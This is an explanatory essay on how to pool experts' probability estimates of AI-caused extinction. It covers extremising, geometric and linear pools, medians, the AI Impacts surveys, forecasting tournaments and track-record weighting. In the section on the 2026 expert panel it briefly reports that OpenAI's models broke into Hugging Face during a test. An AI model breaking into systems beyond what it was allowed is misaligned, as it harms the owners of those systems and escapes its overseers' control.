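Their other explanation applies to both pools. A sensible forecaster who suspects they are missing information will stay closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. If different forecasters are missing different things, the group knows more than any member and should be more confident. Suppose five forecasters all started at 50%, found separate evidence, and now all say 60%. Each forecaster's evidence favours the event by 1.5 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The geometric pool is 60%, and raising its odds to the power of 5 corrects it to 88%. If all five had read the same report, 60% would already be right and the power should be 1.

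*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a formal model to show that the right power therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In the study of 69 geopolitical events, the best powers lay between about 1.2 and 3.9. Baron and his co-authors used 2.5 as an illustration, but also found cases where the best power was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. On the 847 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 worsened the geometric pool's log score, while a power of about 1.5 helped in later tests. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some power would always have improved them, so success in hindsight is only weak evidence for a particular power.

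Eric Neyman, who wrote *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, and Tim Roughgarden derived the power that guarantees the best worst-case performance, rather than fitting one to past results. They assumed that each extra expert adds less new information than the one before. The power is 1.53 for five experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, for a large group. Their proof is about estimates of a quantity rather than log odds, so using the power here goes beyond what they proved, and Neyman thinks people should ultimately set it from data.

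### The starting probability

Neyman and Roughgarden's method also differs from the usual one by moving the pooled estimate away from the probability the experts started with, before they had any separate evidence, rather than away from 50%. This difference matters a great deal for AI. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise extremises away from the average outcome expected in advance.

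The five forecasters at 60% show why. If they had all started at 80% instead of 50%, their separate evidence would point against the event, and the right answer would be about 3% instead of 88%. To allow for this, we can write the starting log odds as s and the average log odds of the experts as m. The extremised log odds are then

s + a(m − s).

With a starting probability of 50%, s is 0 and the formula reduces to the usual one. On Metaculus, replacing 50% with the share of questions that had resolved "yes", about 36%, improved the log score of Neyman's method from 0.351 to 0.340. That test used hindsight, because the 36% came from the same questions.

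For the five-estimate example, the starting probability makes far more difference than the choice between odds and probabilities.

| Starting probability | Power 1 (no extremising) | Power 1.73 | Power 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.4% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| 1% | 13.4% | 53.0% | 90.2% |

The usual method, which assumes the experts started at 50%, gives a risk of 3.8% or even 0.9%. The second figure is below four of the five estimates. If the experts instead started at 1%, perhaps because species rarely die out in any given century, then an average of 13.4% means they found a lot of evidence for catastrophe, and extremising pushes the answer above 50%.

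Nobody knows which row is right, because we have no set of resolved questions about superintelligence from which to calculate a starting rate. The experts probably didn't share a starting point either, since the two sides in the 2023 project began from different facts about the past.

The case that the experts have separate evidence is also weak. AI researchers have different experience, and some safety researchers have seen test results that others haven't. But most of the arguments about extinction are public, and the participants in the 2023 project still disagreed after two months of sharing theirs. A novice can't measure how much the experts' information overlaps, doesn't know the starting probability, and has no record of whether extinction forecasts tend to be too cautious or too bold. Extremising requires some idea of all three. Someone who can't assess the arguments should therefore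 not extremise the pooled estimate, whether that would raise or lower it.

### Which assumptions favour each average

Averaging the odds makes most sense if the experts are all trying to estimate the same thing from similar information, and their errors are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It also makes sense if people who give extreme answers usually know more. In a discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one commenter simulated experts who all follow the same story but stop reading at different, unknown times. Those who read longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

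Tammet and colleagues give a case in which the geometric pool of two forecasts is exactly right even though the experts have separate evidence. This requires both experts to have started at 50% and reported log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The pool adds their log odds and halves the total, which cancels the exaggeration. With five experts, each would have to exaggerate by a factor of five, which is hard to believe of any real panel.

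Averaging the probabilities makes more sense than averaging the odds if the experts hold incompatible models and one of those models is roughly right, or if an extreme figure is more likely to reflect carelessness than knowledge. Neither average is right when experts have independent evidence and report it accurately.

The AI estimates fit the assumptions for averaging probabilities somewhat better than those for averaging log odds. The 2023 project suggests that the experts disagree mainly about how the world works, and an error would have to multiply the odds by nearly 5,000 to explain the gap between one person's 95% and another group's 0.4%. But the two medians from the 2022 tournament, 3% and 0.4%, look more like noisy answers to one question. For these, averaging the log odds, which gives 1.1%, is at least as reasonable as averaging the probabilities, which gives 1.7%.

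## Medians and the surveys of experts

The median is the middle estimate when you put the estimates in order. In the five-estimate example it is 10%, and it stays at 10% if Yampolskiy's 99.99% replaces Soares's figure and Huang's 0% replaces the superforecasters'. News reports of expert surveys usually quote medians, such as the 5% or 10% risk attributed to AI researchers.

### How medians and trimmed means work

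With an even number of estimates, the median is halfway between the middle two. A trimmed mean is a compromise between a median and an ordinary average. You drop the highest and lowest estimates and average the rest. Here, that gives (25% + 10% + 3%)/3 = 12.7%.

| Change to the example | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7% | 12.7% | 10% |
| 95% becomes 99.99% | 27.7% | 12.7% | 10% |
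| 0.4% becomes 0% | 26.6% | 12.7% | 10% |
| 25% becomes 50% | 31.7% | 21.0% | 10% |
| 10% becomes 5% | 25.7% | 11.0% | 5% |
| leave out the 95% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| leave out the 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Experts at either extreme can't move the median by exaggerating. Moving it arbitrarily far would take control of about half the answers, whereas one expert can move a geometric pool without limit. But the median changes a lot depending on who is left out, falling to 6.5% without Soares and rising to 17.5% without the superforecasters. It therefore protects well against wild answers but much less well against a badly chosen list of experts.

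A reader who uses the median also doesn't have to choose between averaging probabilities and averaging odds. Converting probabilities to odds or log odds doesn't change their order, so with an odd number of estimates, the same expert's estimate is in the middle on all three scales.

The disadvantage of the median is that it discards almost everything said by the experts away from the middle. Suppose 51 experts say 0.4% and 49 say 95%. The median is 0.4%, although a reader who thought each expert equally likely to be right should estimate about 47%. If two of the 51 switched to 95%, the median would jump to 95%.

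Similarly, in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the highest of the 11 sceptics ended at 2% and the lowest of the 11 concerned participants at 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%. Nobody gave that estimate, and the other 20 people could have changed theirs a great deal without moving the median. The linear pool of the same answers was 12.1%. Medians work best when most experts are fairly close together and a few are far out, and badly when the experts form two camps.

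### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted medians come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, which received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to every author from six such venues whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people, and 15% replied.

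The latest wave went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 of the replies.

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another version added "within the next 100 years". The third was about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

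In 2023, the 1,321 answers to the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions in the later wave (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The medians for the two versions of the question are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the version about control can't describe a likelier event than the general version. Yet its median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the general version's was 5%. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but as a group they gave the narrower event twice the probability. This gap came from a slight change of wording, whereas neither median changed in the 14 months between the two waves.

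### Why the median doubled

Much of a jump from 5% to 10% probably comes from people answering in round numbers, even though it looks like a large change of opinion.

Most people asked for a probability choose a number like 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% rather than 7% or 8%. The median is therefore usually one of those numbers too, and it doesn't change until enough people move from one to the next. Suppose 55 of 100 respondents say 5% or less and 45 say 10% or more, with the middle two both at 5%. If six people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

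The survey's other numbers fit this explanation. In the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 wave, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The 51% must belong to the version about losing control, because only that version had a median of 10%. On the general version, then, between 38% and 50% of respondents already gave 10% or more in 2023, and about half did by the end of 2024. At most an eighth of respondents would have had to move from below 10% to 10% or above. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the later wave's quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, which are also all round numbers.

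Round numbers explain the size of the jump but not why answers rose at all. The mean rose by 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 in the imaginary case. Chance could nearly account for that. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 24 points, and about half of the respondents saw the general version, as in 2023, the typical sampling error in the difference between the two means is about 1.1 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap as large as 2.1 points roughly one time in 20. The lower response rate could also have changed who answered.

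Some of the increase may well be real. Researchers also brought forward the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2047 in the 2023 wave to 2042. People who expect powerful AI sooner may worry about it more. But the change may have been as small as a few people in every hundred choosing the next round number up, so "AI researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled" describes it poorly.

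### Wording and what respondents meant

AI Impacts acknowledges that because the question also covers disempowerment, it is unclear how much of the 5% is extinction. That share may be low, it says, because some respondents wrote in to mention other disasters. Public accounts rarely include this qualification. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that headlines about the 2023 survey all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

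Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the survey question also covered disempowerment, and it didn't ask researchers to assume that development continues, so some may have given low answers because they expect governments to step in.

Other questions in the survey show how much wording can change an answer. In the 2024 wave, the 50% date was 2042 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2098 for being able to automate every occupation. The two milestones sound almost the same, and the survey's authors say it isn't clear why the dates differ so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AI, lists sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

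More worryingly, estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The 2022 forecasting tournament's researchers gave one group of people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary way. If survey respondents say 5% because they think of probabilities as whole numbers between 0 and 100, they may believe the probability is far smaller.

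AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million but felt they had to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also points out that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, but if the criticism were right, they should have given lower ones.

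That is a good defence of the median. It helps less with the bottom quarter of the survey, where people said 1% or less and could have meant almost anything. Their answers barely affect a median or a mean, but a geometric pool would change a lot depending on what they meant. A geometric pool couldn't combine the full set of answers anyway, because *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%.

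### Who answers

Only 10% or 15% of the people invited responded. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, and that this inflates the results.

AI Impacts doesn't think the response rate is unusually low. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get about 10%. AI Impacts paid respondents (the FAQ mentions $50 each), sent repeated reminders, and described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end of the survey, so hardly anyone quit when extinction came up.

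The most useful check on whether committed campaigners produced the headline figure is the median among people with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median was 5%, the same as for everyone, so the headline figure would have been the same without the campaigners.

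Other response biases don't all shift the estimates in the same direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so representing them fully would have raised those estimates slightly.

These checks all concern the 2023 survey's median of 5%. The December 2024 median of 10% is more fragile, because only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If researchers who would give at least 10% were k times as likely to reply as the rest, and s is their share of everyone invited, then their share of the replies is ks/(ks + 1 − s). Setting this to 51% and solving for s gives their true share for any k.

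| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| no likelier | 51% |
| 5% likelier | 49.8% |
| one and a half times as likely | 41% |
| twice as likely | 34% |
| three times as likely | 26% |

If worried researchers were just 5% more likely to answer the survey than their colleagues, the median for the whole profession would be below 10%. Even if they were three times as likely to answer, about a quarter of the profession would still put the risk at 10% or more. The exact median shouldn't carry much weight, but the survey does refute the idea that hardly any AI researchers take the risk seriously.

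Critics also object to the sponsor, AI Impacts, because many people in the field know it as part of the AI safety community and its funders may hope for alarming results. AI Impacts answers that it finds money for this work easily, so it has little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money goes on payments meant to reduce bias. Readers have to take that on trust, but its other evidence is better. In 2022 the team sent invitations under different names and logos, including MIRI's and Oxford's, and response rates barely changed, although it admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. The wording of the questions is also public, so anyone can check it for a slant.

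The sample has another, less discussed gap because the survey finds people through their publications, and companies at the frontier of AI now publish less. Portfolio reports that the authors think researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented. It is hard to say which way this biases the median, since these companies employ both Hubinger and many people who are far less concerned.

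### Few researchers name extinction unprompted

A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London looks like the most damaging evidence against the AI Impacts figures. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one.

AI Impacts calls that survey's methods weaker than its own. The response rate was 4%, the researchers chose the population in a way that outsiders can't check, and they apparently excluded about 20% of the completed questionnaires. These are fair points, but I doubt they explain the result, because AI Impacts' own respondents rank their worries in much the same order. In the December 2024 wave, 83% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

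Both surveys can be right. Someone who is almost sure that deepfakes will damage elections, and who sees a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment at some unknown date, could reasonably name deepfakes when asked what worries them. People answer open questions with what is already on their minds, and may never mention an outcome they would consider if asked about it directly.

Someone who really believed there was a one-in-ten chance of humanity's end would probably bring it up. About half of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But only 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI development went more slowly, and just as many preferred it faster. Some may think a slowdown wouldn't help, or expect the danger to be decades away. Others probably wrote 10% because they were asked for a number, and don't hold the belief firmly enough to act on it.

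Surveys that require a numerical estimate also leave out experts who decline to give one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put it at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

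### The 2022 tournament

Most of these surveys take a few minutes per question. In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a slower exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other subjects spent months on the same questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

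The AI domain experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Extinction was strictly defined as a human population below 5,000. Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of a lesser catastrophe by 2100, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 12% among the domain experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters.

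Comparing the two questions shows where the groups parted. The experts' figure for extinction is a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth, so both seem to have thought that most such catastrophes would leave survivors. They disagreed far more about whether AI would kill on that scale in the first place. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, because different people may be in the middle each time.)

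The estimates also varied far more than the medians show. Among the experts and superforecasters together, the middle 90% of estimates for human extinction from AI ran from below one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who said exactly zero.

The organisers expected months of discussion to bring the two sides closer, but it hardly did. The two sides disagreed more about AI than about any other risk in the tournament. This result led to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which also hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' good record on short-run questions doesn't settle who was right, because none of those questions was about extinction.

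### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every few weeks or months. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about the same kind of catastrophe as in the tournament. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relays the medians.

| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
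|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' median for 2100 is less than half what it was, and the superforecasters' is slightly higher. But the panel's experts are mostly different people from the tournament's, so this doesn't show that the two sides are converging or that experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' tenfold increase for 2030 is more striking, although both figures are tiny. The answers also predate OpenAI's disclosure in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

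The panel's median estimates depend greatly on what people are told to assume about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios for 2030. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant, and 10% in the rapid one, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

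The estimates depend even more on how bad the event has to be. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The superforecasters think serious harm is slightly more likely than the experts do, but are more doubtful that it will grow into the deaths of hundreds of millions.

For the same reason, surveys that appear to contradict each other may be compatible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. That is more than 30 times the panel's 0.3% for the same year. But "catastrophic" in that survey could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths.

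Even careful organisers can oversimplify their own results. The panel asked experts what share of its members would eventually say that the world in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute at first presented this as a plain probability, but expecting 23% of a panel to choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute restored the original wording after criticism.

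### Means, medians and the choice of population

In most of these surveys the mean is well above the median, because answers can't fall below zero but can be very high. In the December 2024 wave, the highest answers accounted for much of the mean, which was about 18%. The quartiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, so the lowest quarter of respondents averaged at most 1%, the next at most 10%, and the third at most 25%. Together they contributed no more than 9 points to the mean. The top quarter contributed the other 9 points or more, so its average must have been at least 36%.

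The median of 10% is the estimate of a researcher in the middle of the profession. The mean of 18% is the linear pool of all the answers, so the arguments for and against linear pooling apply to it.

The choice between them usually matters less than whom the survey asked.

| Group | Outcome and time span | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
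| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | adapted from the researchers' question | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and the figures cover only the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. Self-selection probably explains some of their higher median, and it is clearer in the Harvard audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives that audience's answers from before the event, so the speakers could not have raised them. Its question differed slightly from the researchers' and was asked more than two years later, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the gap between the researchers' 5% and the audience's figure of about 50%.

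Some collections of expert opinion are not surveys. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of the leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade says it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Their arguments may be worth hearing, but the median of their estimates would mainly reflect how Palisade chose them.

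In the surveys that report both, the mean is at most about three times the median, a ratio reached in the 2023 wave. Gaps between groups of respondents tend to be larger. The Harvard audience's median was around ten times the AI researchers'. In the tournament, where both groups answered the same question in the same months, the domain experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The 2026 panel is a partial exception, since its experts and superforecasters differ only by a factor of two for 2100.

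A large number of respondents doesn't make a population the right one to survey either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the human researchers. The models learned from text that discusses expert surveys and were probably repeating it, so their agreement with the researchers' median is not strong confirmation. By Barnett's test, answers that a reader could have predicted from the surveys add nothing to them.

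Merging everybody into one list still means choosing how much weight each group gets. The 1,489 researchers who answered in December 2024 outnumber the 59 safety leaders by 25 to 1, so the median of the combined list would be the researchers' 10%. If each group counts equally instead, the median of the two group medians is 17.5%.

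## Weighting experts by their track records

Equal weights make sense for a reader who can't tell which experts are more reliable. Past accuracy might help with that, and a reader can check it without following any technical argument, which is why Goldman thought it might be the most useful evidence a novice could have. Good methods exist for turning a track record into a weight, but finding a record that is at all relevant to extinction is much harder.

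### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s for risks that nobody can measure directly, and public bodies have since used it for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. For each one, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a food poisoning study that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

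Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance alone. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" would avoid being wrong without telling us anything useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off.

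Here is a simplified version for three experts who answered ten test questions with equally narrow ranges.

| Ranges that missed the truth | Chance that a calibrated expert misses at least as many | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | 90% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.0009% | almost 0% |

If the second expert were twice as informative as the first, the weights of those two would be 82% and 18%. Narrow ranges can therefore make up for slightly worse calibration, but not for calibration as poor as the third expert's.

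Finally, the organisers take a weighted average of the experts' answers to the question they care about. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, mostly because it requires finding good test questions. Soares, Hinton and LeCun have never taken such a test, and nobody has written one for extinction.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

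Performance weights usually do better than equal weights in Cooke's own data. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two in 33 studies. When they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, performance weights did better in 32. That test is too easy, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and by 2020 the count was 42 of 49.

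The improvement is smaller than those counts suggest. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted answers were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (average scores of 0.43 and 0.54), but they scored better overall because they were more informative. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the middle estimates were from the truth. Simply averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors about 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted combination of the experts' full ranges. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and weighting them by performance reduced the error by only about a further 12%.

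They also found that experts differ in skill. When they shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, the gap between good and bad experts shrank far more than chance could explain. In more than a third of the 33 earlier studies, the most commonly used version of the method put all the weight on one person. Trusting a single expert can therefore be a good rule if that expert was chosen by a test.

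Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers, so outside checks matter. Earlier ones gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Those checks left out one question at a time. Cooke objects that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the method has to predict the answer to that question. Bolger and Rowe also criticized the method, and *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that they had ignored the public data on its performance.

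Weighting has worked less well in economics. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, reports that plain averages often beat more sophisticated schemes, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. This is partly because the best weights are hard to estimate. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), weights estimated from past errors can be further from the best ones than equal weights are. Economies also change, so a model that did well in one decade may do badly in the next.

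In forecasting tournaments about world events, weighting by past performance has helped. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared a prediction market with polls of forecasters. The market beat a plain average of the polls, but it lost to polls of teams once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the combined forecasts. Pavel Atanasov, the study's lead author, told Penn Today that "accounting for skill improved the overall results", although the researchers had made several changes at once.

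*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* studied 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 events. It weighted people by how much they improved the group's forecast, which worked better than weighting them equally or by their individual accuracy. That makes sense because someone who repeats the consensus can be accurate without adding anything to it.

These tournaments suit performance weights because they have many similar questions that resolve quickly. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes skill at such questions as a stable trait, so last year's best forecasters will probably do well again this year.

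### Bayesian reweighting

A simpler rule needs only a list of past forecasts. After each question resolves, you multiply every expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If expert i has the weight wᵢ and gave the outcome a probability of qᵢ, the new weight is

wᵢqᵢ / Σ wⱼqⱼ.

This applies Bayes' rule to the linear pool's underlying assumption that one expert has the right probabilities and you don't know which. Suppose two experts have equal weights and give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%. If the event happens, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. If it doesn't, their weights become 1/4 and 3/4, because they had given that outcome 20% and 60%.

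It can take many questions to identify the better expert. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one expert always says 70% while another always says 60%. The ratio of the first expert's weight to the second's typically grows by about 2% per question, so it takes around 140 questions to reach 20 to 1. After 38 questions, the worse expert still has nearly a one-in-four chance of being ahead.

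The rule also permanently removes all weight from an expert who gives 0% to something that then happens, however accurate they were before. The questions have to be reasonably independent, too. If ten questions all depend on whether one new technology works, multiplying the ten probabilities counts a single surprise ten times.

Learning weights for a geometric pool is harder still, because one confident mistake can ruin the pooled forecast before the weights adjust. Suppose two equally weighted experts give an event one in a million and 50%, and it happens. A linear pool would have given it 25%, but a geometric pool only 0.1%. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden found a procedure whose average shortfall against the best fixed weights in hindsight shrinks towards zero as questions accumulate. But their proof requires the experts to be at least roughly calibrated,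 which is in dispute for experts estimating AI catastrophe.

Track records can mislead even when they are public. The philosopher Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin repeatedly, interpreted the results with some error, and listened to the colleagues whose predictions had been best so far. They ended up less accurate than scientists who ignored each other. They also became worse at recognising the best among them, because they settled too early on the views of a few. So an AI researcher's good record is more informative if they earned it without following the same leaders as everyone else.

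### The tournament's short-run results

A journalist at Vox couldn't tell which of two well-informed people was right about the pace of AI, and turned to the 2022 forecasting tournament. It is a natural place to look because the participants forecast near-term events as well as the risk of extinction, and the near-term forecasts now have scores.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less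 accurate than the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI ability.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
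| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts did better on AI, so which group seems better at forecasting depends on which subject a reader checks.

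Two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, beat the typical individual in both groups. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Performance weighting would therefore favour an algorithm that predicts no change. Such an algorithm gives extinction a probability of zero, and its record would stay excellent until a catastrophe happened.

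The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks such as extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

### One update, worked through

The olympiad result is the most striking of the four AI surprises, so it is a good test of how far a track record can move a pooled estimate. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Averaging the two with equal weights gives a starting estimate of 1.7%.

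The experts gave 8.6% to the gold and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. The experts' new weight is

0.086 / (0.086 + 0.023) ≈ 79%,

and the superforecasters' is 21%. The pooled estimate becomes 0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% ≈ 2.4%.

That large shift in the weights changes the pooled estimate only slightly. Counting all four tests would raise the experts' advantage to about 65 to 1 and give them 98.5% of the weight, but the pooled estimate would still be just under the experts' own 3%. Multiplying all four ratios is also wrong, because all four tests reflect the same surprise that language models improved faster than people expected.

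The olympiad matters even less in the five-estimate example, because the other three estimates come from people who didn't take part in the tournament. The result can only shift weight between the 3% and 0.4% estimates, which raises the average of all five from 26.7% to 27.0%.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If it happens, a reader who had weighted the two groups equally should give the experts 90% of the weight, which raises the pooled estimate to 2.7%. If it doesn't, the experts' weight drops to 48% and the estimate falls only to 1.6%, since both groups thought it unlikely.

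### Why the record may not bear on extinction

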